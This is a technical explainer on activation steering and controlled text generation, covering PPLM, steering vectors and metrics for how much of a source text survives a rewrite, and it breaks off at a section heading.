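# Steering hidden activations to control generated text, and how much of the source text survives

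## What does it mean to change one attribute of a text and keep the rest?

Controlled generation means using a language model to produce text with a chosen attribute, such as a positive sentiment, a formal register, a topic or the style of one author. Some methods use activation steering, which changes the numbers the model computes internally as it generates text, to move the output towards the attribute. People also use these methods to rewrite existing texts. A company may want a politer version of a curt reply, and a software tester may need a favourable version of a complaint, to check whether a sentiment classifier reacts to the difference. The rewrite should take on the attribute but otherwise match the original, called the source text. Content preservation is how much of the source's meaning remains, and drift is any change that the new attribute did not require.

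*Generate Your Counterfactuals* (Madaan, Padhi and colleagues, 2021) uses the sentence "I am very disappointed with the service" to illustrate how a program can produce test sentences for a text classifier. Replacing "disappointed" with "pleased" changes the sentiment from negative to positive and leaves the other six words unchanged.

### How a language model writes

A language model predicts text one token at a time. Tokens are the units of its vocabulary: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. For any run of tokens the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes with the chain rule:

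P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The model writes by selecting a next token, appending it and predicting again from the longer text. It does not revise earlier tokens, so each one stays in the context for everything after it.

Most language models are transformers, networks of stacked layers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes how a token passes through one. The model first turns the token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original 2017 transformer). Each layer then adds its output to that vector. A model may have 12 to 96 layers or more. The vectors inside the layers are the hidden activations.

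Information passes between tokens through attention. For every token, an attention layer computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query of the current token with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values according to those weights. Later tokens have no influence on earlier ones. The keys and values of the earlier text therefore stay fixed, and the software can store them instead of computing them again. This store is the key-value cache. Madaan and colleagues denote it by H and describe one step of generation as

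oₜ₊₁, Hₜ₊₁ = LM(yₜ, Hₜ)

where yₜ is the newest token and oₜ₊₁ holds the scores for the next one. At this step the model has access to the earlier text only through H, so an alteration of H can affect every later prediction. Several steering methods intervene there.

The scores in o are logits, one real number for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a January 2026 draft chapter for the same textbook, give a toy example with four candidates to follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all". Sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "the" about a third of the time. Sampling can also use a temperature, a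 number that divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Because sampling is random, the same model can produce several different rewrites of the same source.

### Writing with an attribute and rewriting with one

Plain controlled generation draws the output text y from the distribution p(y | a), where a is the attribute. Rewriting draws y from p(y | x, a), where x is the source text. Madaan and colleagues use these two expressions to distinguish their task from earlier work on controlled generation. Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021) make the same distinction for style transfer, which changes a text's style while maintaining its main meaning, in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*. They point out that ordinary conditioned generation constrains only the output's style,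 while style transfer requires two texts to differ in style and be similar in content, "for some definition of 'similar'".

In practice the extra x makes a large difference. "The food was wonderful" is a perfectly good draw from p(y | positive). As a rewrite of the complaint it fails, because the service has vanished from it. Bayes' rule shows where the gap lies:

p(y | a) ∝ p(y) · p(a | y)

This formula gives a text a high score if the text is likely as language and has the attribute. Neither factor depends on the source text, so nothing in the objective keeps the output close to it. Anyone who wants to rewrite a text with a method built on this formula has to add that constraint separately.

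### Rewriting as a constrained problem

Research on counterfactual text gives the rewriting task a precise form. A counterfactual text is a version of the source with as few changes as possible that a classifier nevertheless puts in a different class. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, a review of 66 studies, state the problem as follows:

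minimise dist(x, c) over texts c, subject to f(c) = y′

Here c is the rewrite, f is the classifier, y′ is the label the rewrite should receive, and dist measures how much the rewrite changes the source. For the complaint, f is a sentiment classifier and y′ is "positive". If dist counts changed words and f labels "I am very pleased with the service" positive, that sentence is an exact solution. It changes one word, and the only text with fewer changes is the source itself, which is negative.

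Many methods work with a softened version, which turns the condition into a penalty:

L = dist(x, c) + λ · ℓ(f(c), y′)

The term ℓ is large when the classifier's output is far from the desired label. Minimising L balances staying close to the source against reaching that label, and λ sets the balance. A large λ makes the label more likely to change but allows more changes to the source. If λ is small, the resulting text may be close to the source but still in the old class.

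The formulation came from tabular data, where a program can search for a small change to a few columns that would alter a decision. Text is harder because there are too many possible word sequences to search. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, still use the same constrained problem, but they caution that their closeness scores do not establish that any edit is the smallest possible one. They also write the condition as f(x′) ≠ f(x), where x′ is the rewrite. With two labels, this is equivalent to f(c) = y′. With more labels it is weaker, because a news item that should move from politics to sport would also satisfy it if it were classified as business.

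Counterfactual texts are used to explain classifiers, test them and enlarge their training data. If a classifier's prediction about a person changes when "My friend lives in London" becomes "My friend lives in California", the prediction depended on the place name. A wholesale rewrite would not show which change mattered, so it is important in this field to keep the edited text close to the original. People can write counterfactual texts well, but slowly. Wang and colleagues cite a 2019 project in which making and checking one example took four to five minutes and cost about $0.80. They also distinguish counterfactual texts, which should ideally change a human reader's label as well as the classifier's, from adversarial examples, which make small changes to deceive the classifier without changing the human's label.

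Style transfer fits the same formula with a different measure of distance. Troiano and colleagues give the formal sentence "Please, let us know of your needs" and the casual version "What do you want?". The two make the same request but share no words, so a count of changed words would put them as far apart as possible, while a distance based on meaning would put them close together. Wang and colleagues note that style transfer may rework a whole sentence, and they treat the two tasks as one only in style-transfer studies that also require minimal changes.

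Sentiment falls between style and content. A text can go from formal to casual without changing its message, but a pleased customer is reporting something different from a disappointed one. In sentiment rewriting, "content" can therefore only mean the rest of the message, which here is that the customer is describing their own strong reaction to the service. Any comparison of the whole meaning before and after the rewrite will count the requested change as a loss.

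### How researchers measure the result

The label-flip rate is the share of rewrites that a classifier assigns to a different class from the source:

flip rate = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(cᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

The bracket equals 1 when the label has changed and 0 otherwise. Some studies count only rewrites that reach the intended label and call this measure validity. In style transfer, the measure is usually called transfer strength or style accuracy. The classifier is normally a separate model. Madaan and colleagues trained one for each of their datasets, generated several rewrites of each source text and reported the percentage that changed class.

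Several metrics measure different aspects of closeness to the source. Word edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a value between 0 and 1. The table applies this measure to rewrites of the complaint. Madaan and colleagues' method produced the last two rewrites and the one with "pleased with the service". The one with "witty" comes from an adversarial attack that they ran for comparison.

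| Rewrite | Word edits | Normalised distance |
|---|---|---|
| I am very disappointed with the service (a copy) | 0 | 0 |
| I am very pleased with the service | 1 | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 |
| I am very witty with the service | 1 | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 |
| I am very happy with this service | 2 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |
| I am very pleased to get a good service | 5 | 5/9 ≈ 0.56 |

The change from "the service" to "this service" is the mildest form of drift, because it was not needed to make the sentiment positive. In the last row, the speaker is glad to get good service instead of judging the service they received. This is a larger departure from the source, and the distance reflects that.

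BLEU compares sequences of words. Papineni and colleagues introduced it in 2002 to score machine translations against human ones, and rewriting studies also compute it against the source text. For each length n from 1 to 4, it takes the share pₙ of the rewrite's n-word sequences (n-grams) that also occur in the source, counting a repeated sequence no more often than the source contains it. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, times a penalty B for outputs that are too short:

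BLEU-4 = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Source and rewrite both have seven words in the "pleased" example, so B is 1. The counts are these:

| Length n | Sequences in the rewrite | Also in the source | pₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 (all but "pleased") | 6/7 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 ("I am", "am very", "with the", "the service") | 4/6 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 ("I am very", "with the service") | 2/5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0/4 |

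The changed word is the fourth of seven, so every four-word sequence includes it and none matches. One zero makes the product zero, so a rewrite that keeps six words out of seven has a BLEU-4 of 0. Every rewrite in the earlier table except the copy also scores 0, including the one with five edits. The score also depends on whether the full stop counts as a token. Madaan and colleagues print the sentence with a full stop, and if it counts, "with the service." is a matching four-token sequence. The shares become 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5, and BLEU-4 rises to exactly 0.5. Smoothed variants of BLEU replace zero counts with small positive numbers, and scores over a whole collection pool the counts of many sentences, which makes a zero unlikely.

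Sentence-embedding similarity is an attempt to compare meanings instead of words. An encoder, which is a separate neural network, turns each text into a single vector, and the measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| · |v|)

The cosine similarity of two sentence vectors is 1 when they point the same way. *Style Transfer in Text* (2017) used an early version of this measure that built sentence vectors from word vectors, for instance by averaging them. Later studies use encoders trained on whole sentences. A good paraphrase can score high even if it shares few words with the source. The score depends on the encoder, and it doesn't distinguish the change the user asked for from other changes.

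Tree-edit distance measures how much two sentences differ in grammatical structure. A parser builds a constituency tree of nested noun phrases, verb phrases and so on for each sentence, and the distance is the smallest number of operations on the nodes that turns one tree into the other. Replacing "disappointed" with "pleased" leaves the tree unchanged if the parser gives both words the same category and the comparison leaves out the words themselves. "Pleased to get a good service" has a different tree because it replaces a prepositional phrase with an infinitive.

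Perplexity stands in for fluency. It measures how well a language model predicts the rewrite:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Lower values mean more predictable text. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity depends heavily on how a model divides text into tokens, so comparisons are safest between models that tokenize the same way. The formula does not use the source text, so a fluent sentence about something else can have a very low perplexity.

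### Why the demands conflict

It is easy to do well on any one of these measures alone. *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* (2019) observes that a program that returns its input unchanged preserves content perfectly but transfers no style. *Style Transfer in Text* notes that a model that generates only words of the target style can reach 100 per cent transfer strength. "I am very witty with the service" fails in a third way, because it makes no sense even though it is as close to the complaint as the "pleased" version.

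Between these extremes, a text that must stay close to its source has fewer places to express the attribute, and the available edits may not read well. *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) measured this by varying how much of the source its program could replace. On film reviews, raising the share of masked tokens from 30 to 50 per cent increased the proportion of rewrites with the intended label from 75.8 to 93.2 per cent and lowered perplexity from 67 to 51, a sign of more fluent text. It also doubled the normalised edit distance from 0.33 to 0.66. On a set of much shorter texts, more masking again changed the label more often and increased the edit distance, but perplexity hardly changed, so more masking does not always improve fluency.

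Older style-transfer systems show the same tension between changing style and preserving content. In the comparison reported in *Text Style Transfer* (2020), DRLST changed sentiment most strongly but preserved content poorly. The template method that kept the most content in a formality task was weaker at changing the style. Troiano and colleagues add that strong style changes tend to make the output less readable.

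The difficulty persists in larger models. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models descriptions of people and houses with two to four variable facts, such as age and education. The models had to predict, for example, whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers collected each model's predictions for every combination of facts, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each answer. They then asked the model for an input that would reverse its own answer. On the income data, this worked in 97 per cent of cases on average. When they asked for the smallest such change, the success rate fell to 36 per cent.

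OpenAI's o3 illustrates both failures. When it was not asked for a small change, its answers always reversed its prediction, but they overshot the nearest sufficient change by 16 to 50 per cent of the span of the data, depending on the dataset. When it was asked for a small change, only about 40 per cent of its answers reversed the prediction, and those overshot by 1 or 2 per cent.

These inputs are tables written as sentences, and nothing in an age of 43 shows where a model will start to predict a higher income. In the complaint, one word clearly expresses the sentiment, so changing the label should conflict less with keeping the text. The study by Kalyvas and colleagues of ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families suggests that it does. In film reviews, replacing a few sentiment words often changed the label and left most of the text intact. Some conflict remained, though. When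 a prompt had the model first name the decisive evidence and then edit it, the rewrites stayed closer to the original, but fewer of them changed the label.

Changing the style can conflict with preserving the content, so the ranking of two methods can depend on how a study combines its scores. The 2019 reinforcement-learning paper divides the product of the content and style scores by their sum, so an unchanged copy with a style score of zero gets an overall score of zero. A 2025 competition in detoxification, the rewriting of abusive text in neutral language, multiplies scores for style, content and fluency. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) reports that the content score gives a weight of 0.4 to similarity with the source and 0.6 to similarity with a human rewrite. The human rewrite already contains the requested change, so that part of the score does not penalize the change, but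 someone must write a reference for every source. *Style Transfer in Text* had argued against using a single score because some uses need a strong change of style and others need the content to be preserved.

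## How does controlled generation shift a model's hidden activations?

Researchers change a model's hidden activations in two main ways. In gradient steering, they compute a new change for every token, using gradients from a small model that scores the text for the desired attribute. With steering vectors, they add a fixed direction, usually computed in advance, to the activations while the model writes. Gradient steering became popular first, but most current work uses steering vectors.

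### Gradient steering

In *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 towards chosen topics and sentiments without retraining it. PPLM uses the Bayes' rule formula from the previous section, p(y | a) ∝ p(y) · p(a | y). GPT-2 supplies p(y), and a much smaller attribute model supplies p(a | y). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so raising log p(a | y) without lowering log p(y) makes the text more probable given the attribute. PPLM searches for changes to GPT-2's activations that do this.

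The simplest attribute model is a list of words. The list for science includes "atom", "laboratory" and "laws". Its score is the log of the total probability that GPT-2 gives to the listed words as the next token:

log p(a | y) = log Σ pₜ₊₁(wᵢ)

In the earlier example of "So long and thanks for", "your" had a probability of 0.15 and "that" had 0.08, so a list of those two words would score log 0.23. Raising the score increases the total probability of the listed words. It also made related words outside the list more likely. In one science passage, for example, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word.

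Word lists don't capture some attributes well, so for sentiment the researchers trained a single-layer classifier on labelled sentences from film reviews. The classifier takes the average of the model's output vectors, including the vector for one token ahead. That token does not exist yet, and sampling one would interrupt the gradient calculation, so PPLM feeds in a blend of all the candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

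For each new token, the program goes through these steps:

1. It runs the language model forward and computes log p(a | y) with the attribute model.
2. It runs a backward pass, which gives the gradient of that score with respect to the numbers in the key-value cache H. The gradient is the direction in which the score rises fastest.
3. It moves the cache a small distance in that direction.
4. It repeats the first three steps, for 3 to 10 updates in all.
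5. It runs the model forward with the altered cache, samples a token and moves on to the next position.

The third step follows this rule, where ΔH is the total change to the cache and starts at zero:

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, with g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

Here α is the step size, ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, and γ sets how strongly the rule evens out that length. With γ = 1, which the researchers used for sentiment, every step has length α regardless of ‖g‖.

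The existing words stay the same, but their cached keys and values change. When the prompt contains a source text to rewrite, the cache includes that text's keys and values, so updating the whole cache changes the only record of the source that the model can use. Dathathri and colleagues updated the whole cache to control sentiment, but for word lists they updated only the entries for the five most recent tokens, which gave more fluent passages.

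### One step with numbers

A two-coordinate activation, h = (1, 0), is enough to show the update. Suppose a classifier computes the probability of positive sentiment as sigmoid(w · h), with w = (0, 1). The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a probability.

At the start, w · h is 0, so the probability is 0.50. The gradient of its logarithm is (1 − 0.50) · w = (0, 0.5). Normalising this to length one gives (0, 1), and a step of length one moves h to (1, 1), where w · h is 1 and the probability is 0.73. A second step moves h to (1, 2) and raises the probability to 0.88. Without normalisation, the first step would have reached only (1, 0.5), with a probability of 0.62, and later steps would have shrunk as the classifier's probability approached one.

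The first coordinate stays at 1 because this classifier does not use it. If that coordinate represented the subject of the text, the step would have changed the sentiment without changing the subject. Real activations seldom keep the two in separate coordinates, which is one source of the drift described in the next section.

### Keeping the text fluent

An update that follows only log p(a | y) soon produces text that scores well with the classifier and reads badly. PPLM has two safeguards, and both pull the output back towards unsteered GPT-2. One is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the steered next-token distribution p̃ lies from the unsteered distribution p:

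KL(p̃ ‖ p) = Σ p̃ · log(p̃ / p)

Suppose the unsteered model gives "dull" a probability of 0.9 and "wonderful" 0.1, and steering changes these to 0.2 and 0.8. The KL divergence is 0.2 · log(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 · log(0.8/0.1) ≈ 1.36. PPLM multiplies this by 0.01 before including it in the gradient step, so the penalty is mild.

The other safeguard acts on the final probabilities. PPLM samples from a mixture of the two distributions:

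p_final ∝ p̃^γₘ · p^(1 − γₘ)

The mixing weight γₘ was between 0.8 and 0.95. At 0.9, the final probability of "wonderful" in the example is 0.74 instead of 0.8. A weight of 1 would leave the steered distribution unchanged, and a weight of 0 would restore the unsteered model.

These safeguards fail if the step is too large. Dathathri and colleagues steered continuations of "The potato" towards science at increasing step sizes. At 0.01, the model wrote about the potato's supposed health risks and cited researchers. At 0.05, the passage broke down into repetitions of the word "experiment". Stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens reduced the repetition. The researchers also generated ten passages at a time, discarded the repetitive ones and kept those the attribute model scored highest.

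### What people thought of PPLM's output

Dathathri and colleagues compared four variants to separate the effect of the gradient from the effect of picking the best passage. For topics, each variant generated three passages for every combination of seven topics and 20 openings, such as "The issue focused on", for a total of 420. Nine outside annotators compared passages in pairs without knowing which variant had produced them, and could answer "both" or "neither". Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided. They also rated each passage's fluency from 1 to 5. For sentiment, each variant generated 90 passages from 15 openings.

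| Variant | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, one sample | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| GPT-2, best of several | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradient steering, one sample | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Gradient steering, best of several | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Gradient steering accounted for most of the improvement in topic control. For sentiment, steering a single sample was no better than picking the best of several ordinary GPT-2 samples, and it reduced fluency far more. Steering helped most when the unsteered model rarely produced the desired attribute. The gradient alone raised the share of positive passages from 3.7 to 41.5 per cent, but the share of negative passages only from 34.8 to 37.8 per cent.

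The researchers also compared the full method with CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained to respond to about 50 control codes. In direct comparisons, PPLM scored higher than CTRL on topic (56.0 per cent to 50.0) but lower on sentiment (70.0 per cent to 76.7). It beat weighted decoding, which raises the probabilities of suitable tokens without changing the activations, on both topic (47.8 per cent to 35.7) and sentiment (61.1 per cent to 18.9).

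These results date from 2019 and come from a model that is tiny by current standards. The task was also free continuation from openings such as "The potato", which have almost no content to preserve, so the scores don't show how PPLM would treat a source text.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector replaces the search at every token with a subtraction beforehand. Researchers collect activations from texts that have the attribute and from texts that lack it, average each group, and take the difference:

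v = μ₊ − μ₋

During generation the software adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer:

h ← h + α · v

The number α is the steering strength. A negative value pushes the text away from the attribute.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues showed in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023) that a single pair of prompts can be enough to steer a model. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on "Love" and on "Hate", padded to the same number of tokens, and records the activations that enter one chosen layer. It subtracts the second set from the first and multiplies the result by a strength. When the model processes a user's prompt, the software adds this vector at the same layer, at the start of the prompt, and the remaining layers run as usual. The model continued "I hate you because" with an insult when unsteered, and with "you are so beautiful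 and I want to be with you forever" when the vector was added.

Using only one pair of texts is risky because they may differ in more than sentiment. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the positive text has the activation (3, 1) and the negative text (1, −1). The difference is (2, 2), so adding it would change the subject as much as the sentiment. If many pairs differ consistently in the second coordinate but only randomly in the first, the random differences cancel out and the average approaches (0, 2). Adding half of that vector to the original (1, 0) gives (1, 1), the same point the gradient step reached. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) uses hundreds of pairs for this reason.

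*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) describes taking a steering vector from a linear classifier instead of from averages, using the direction perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary. In the toy example, that direction is w. Gradient steering and a fixed vector therefore push in the same direction at every point when a linear classifier reads the steered activation directly. Their directions differ when the score is a nonlinear function of the activation. In PPLM, the score depends on the activation through the rest of the language model, so the best direction depends on the text so far.

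Optimisation is another way to find a vector. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) describes a search for a vector that makes a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model reproduce one particular sentence exactly. Subtracting the vector for a negative sentence from the vector for a positive one gives a sentiment vector, so optimisation and subtraction can be combined.

A direction that reveals a property does not necessarily control it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports tests of seven ways to choose a direction that would make a model answer more questions correctly, including a classifier's weights, its gradient and a difference of averages. None consistently improved results on new questions, though the tests were small. Correctness is a harder target than sentiment, but the result is a reason not to judge a steering vector by how well it classifies.

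### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

Anyone using a steering vector must choose where to add it and how strongly. Turner and colleagues tested their wedding vector at each layer of GPT-2-XL. It already worked at the first layer, and its effect grew up to layer 6 and then declined. At the best layer, more than 90 per cent of the continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2 per cent without steering.

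Later results do not agree on a single best layer, so in practice it has to be found by searching on the model being steered. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) reports a search over 28 layers and eight strengths (224 settings) for steering passages between calm and stormy weather. The middle layers worked best, and going from calm to storm was easier than the reverse. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering worked only in late layers, such as layer 22 of a Gemma model and layer 13 of an OLMo model, where the concept's direction lined up with the final projection that turns activations into token scores. Across 24 groups of concepts, closer alignment predicted a stronger effect.

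Methods also differ in which tokens they steer. Activation addition changes activations at the start of the prompt, which affects later tokens through attention. The 2023 method for Llama 2 adds the vector at every position after the prompt. Whether a source text in the prompt receives the vector directly therefore depends on the method.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, question the habit of using the same strength at every token. They compared a model's activations with and without an instruction in the prompt, while it processed the same response. The difference is the change that the instruction makes, so it can serve as a model for steering. In Llama-3.2-3B, that change was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. The researchers then trained a small function to set the strength from the current activation:

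h ← h + α · λ(h) · v, with λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

Where w · h + b is negative, the activation does not change. This version outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks. On two of them, it also compared well with prompting, which usually outperforms steering. A method that can leave the activations at most tokens unchanged is attractive in principle for rewriting, but these benchmarks tested long free-form answers rather than edits to a source text.

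Steering strength has the clearest theory of any setting. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed difference-of-averages vectors in a simplified model and then checked their predictions on eleven language models. As the strength rises, the share of outputs with the attribute mostly follows an S-shaped curve, barely moving at first, then climbing quickly and levelling off. The probability of most individual tokens instead rises to a peak and then falls, while a few tokens keep gaining probability until they dominate.

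The researchers measured damage by cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, on ordinary text. At strengths near zero, the increase in cross-entropy is proportional to α², so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the damage. At very large strengths, the damage levels off because a transformer rescales the activation to a standard size before computing token scores. If α · v is much larger than everything else, only the direction of v is left after rescaling, and the output stops depending on the prompt, including any source text the model was asked to rewrite.

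They suggest first finding the largest strength before the output degenerates, then choosing the strength below it that gives the most of the attribute while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit. *GrAInS* (2025) instead describes adding the vector and then rescaling the result to the activation's original length. In the toy example, (1, 1) becomes about (0.71, 0.71), and the probability of positive sentiment is 0.67 instead of 0.73. Rescaling also lowers the first coordinate, so keeping the length constant does not keep the rest of the activation constant.

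### Which texts and tokens the vector comes from

A steering vector is built from a set of texts, chosen before the layer and strength. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of texts matters in *Where Steering Signals Come From*. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of target: mentioning a given thing such as coffee, adopting a persona or style, refusing to answer, and writing readable nonsense. They added the vector the same way each time and searched the same range of layers and strengths.

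Each vector came from one of three kinds of text. For an emoji-heavy style, these were an instruction to use many emoji followed by a question, the same instruction and question followed by an answer full of emoji, and the answer alone. Each text supplied either the activation at its last token or the average over all its tokens. The steered models then answered unrelated questions, and an answer passed only if another language model judged that it showed the target property and was still readable.

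| Text | Activations | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | Last token | 33.6% | 50.6% | 58.6% | 47.6% |
| Instruction and question | Average | 16.4% | 40.0% | 43.5% | 33.3% |
| With answer | Last token | 6.0% | 21.0% | 47.3% | 24.8% |
| With answer | Average | 23.1% | 52.7% | 52.1% | 42.6% |
| Answer alone | Last token | 7.8% | 24.1% | 33.0% | 21.6% |
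| Answer alone | Average | 11.9% | 19.3% | 28.1% | 19.8% |

The answers alone gave the weakest vectors, even though they contain the most visible examples of the style. The best average result came from activations taken just before the answer would begin, when the text contained no example of the style. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good vector captures what the model is about to produce, and that text already written is a weaker guide. In Qwen, however, the average over the instruction, question and answer did slightly better.

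They tested this explanation with tasks such as giving the opposite of a word. When the model is given "big", it has to work out the answer before it writes "small", but not afterwards. Vectors from the last token before the answer steered far better than vectors from text that included the answer. In another test, the researchers took the vectors built from the instruction, question and answer and removed their component along the "about to answer" direction. Success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, so those vectors had worked partly because they contained the same signal.

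The finding led to a better method. To steer towards dogs, the researchers give the model an instruction, some examples, and a question with an unfinished answer, such as "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". They record the activation at the last word, then subtract the activation from the same question and unfinished answer without the instruction and examples. This largely cancels out what the two prompts share, such as the question and the sentence's grammar. With simple averaging, success on Gemma rose from 28.8 per cent without subtraction to 60.1 per cent with ordinary negative examples and 86.3 per cent with these matched ones. On Llama, the figures were 16.8, 34.8 and 54.6 per cent.

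The scores in the table are the best across all the layers and strengths the researchers tried, so a user with one fixed setting should expect lower scores. When the researchers chose the settings on one set of questions and tested on another, instructions still scored higher than answers alone. The questions were unrelated to the targets and no source text was involved, so the results apply only indirectly to rewriting. They still have practical value, because someone who builds a style vector by averaging over finished texts in that style is using the weakest method in this comparison.

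### Cost, data and flexibility

PPLM is slow. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) counts a backward pass as twice the work of a forward pass and estimates that PPLM adds the equivalent of three forward passes per token. That estimate assumes one update per token. The 3 to 10 updates that Dathathri and colleagues used would add the equivalent of 9 to 30 forward passes. *Mix and Match* (2022) reports that PPLM took 16 seconds to generate a 20-token sequence, while FUDGE, which uses a classifier to adjust the token probabilities without changing the activations, took 0.4 seconds.

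Applying a steering vector takes almost no extra computation per token, because the software only adds one list of numbers to another. Turner and colleagues point out that their method needs no backward pass, so it works on any machine that can run the model. Most of the work comes earlier, in finding which layer to steer and how strongly. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which commercial services generally do not provide.

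Neither approach needs much data. PPLM can work from a word list with no training, though its sentiment classifier needs labelled sentences. Activation addition needs two prompts. Larger sets of examples make a vector more reliable, but a language model can write the examples. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had one generate 500 texts with each attribute.

Gradient steering, as in PPLM, is more flexible than adding a fixed vector. It can use any attribute model that has a gradient, it can combine several, and its direction adapts to the text so far. A fixed vector always pushes in the same direction, and vectors added together often interfere with each other. However, PPLM is slower, and its updates are harder to interpret than a single direction that a researcher can inspect and reuse.

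Steering methods now usually apply the same vector to every input, and Heyman and Vandeputte describe a large body of such work. They place PPLM among the early methods that computed a new vector for each query, and note that researchers have recently returned to this approach.

One such return is K-Steering, from *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025). It trains a small neural network to recognise several tones or debating styles from the activations at one layer, then uses this classifier's gradient to shift the activations during generation. The gradient doesn't pass through the language model, which avoids most of PPLM's computation. On three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, K-Steering matched or beat averaged vectors and another baseline at producing one, two or three attributes at once. But the main score came from a second classifier of the same design,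 and a language model acting as judge agreed with that classifier in only 10 of 15 selected cases.

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, bring back the other half of PPLM, the penalty for moving away from the unsteered model. They optimise a separate vector for each position in the response and add it just before the final projection into token scores. Each vector u changes the scores by Wu, where W is that projection. For small vectors, the KL divergence at a position is approximately

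KL ≈ ½ · Var(Wu)

with the variance taken over tokens according to their unsteered probabilities. A vector that raises every score equally has zero variance and costs nothing, which is right, because the softmax ignores such a shift. A vector of the same length that changes the ranking of the likeliest words costs much more. A penalty on length alone would treat the two alike.

The method had the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. It does not need gradients through the transformer, but it has to generate and score many complete responses to each prompt to find its vectors. The penalty measures distance from the model's usual output, so it would keep a rewrite close to a source text only if the unsteered model already did so.

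## Why does steered text drift from the source?

Steered text drifts partly because of what the steering optimises and the direction in which it pushes the activations. It also drifts because the model writes by randomly sampling one token at a time, which can change words even without steering. A toy model with a three-word vocabulary can show most of these causes.

### A toy case

Suppose a model is turning the complaint "I am very disappointed with the service" into praise. It has written "I am very pleased with the", and the next word can only be "service", "spa" or "queue". Each word has an output vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the current activation h. The first coordinate of these vectors stands for topic and the second for sentiment. "Spa" is positive, "queue" is negative and "service" is neutral. The activation starts at (1, 0), and steering towards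 positive sentiment adds (0, 2).

| Word | Output vector | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| service | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.58 | 2 | 0.27 |
| spa | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.21 | 3 | 0.72 |
| queue | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.21 | −1 | 0.01 |

The shift changes only the sentiment coordinate, so the logit of "service" stays at 2. Its probability still falls by more than half, because "spa" gains so much and the three probabilities must add up to one. Even a direction that contains no topic can therefore change the topic of a text, since many words carry both topic and sentiment. The change is also unnecessary here, because "pleased" has already made the sentence positive, but a fixed vector is added at every token regardless.

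Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, give a formula that covers any choice between two tokens a and b. If h is the model's final activation and eₐ and e_b are the output vectors, then

log p(a) − log p(b) = h · (eₐ − e_b)

Adding a shift v changes this gap by v · (eₐ − e_b). For "spa" against "service", the difference between the output vectors is (−1, 1), so the shift (0, 2) raises the gap from −1 to +1 and makes "spa" the more likely word. The gap between two words stays the same only if the shift is perpendicular to the difference between their output vectors. A shift perpendicular to all such differences would change no probabilities, so any shift that affects the next token favours some words over others, and the affected words may include ones that don't express the attribute.

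### An objective without the source

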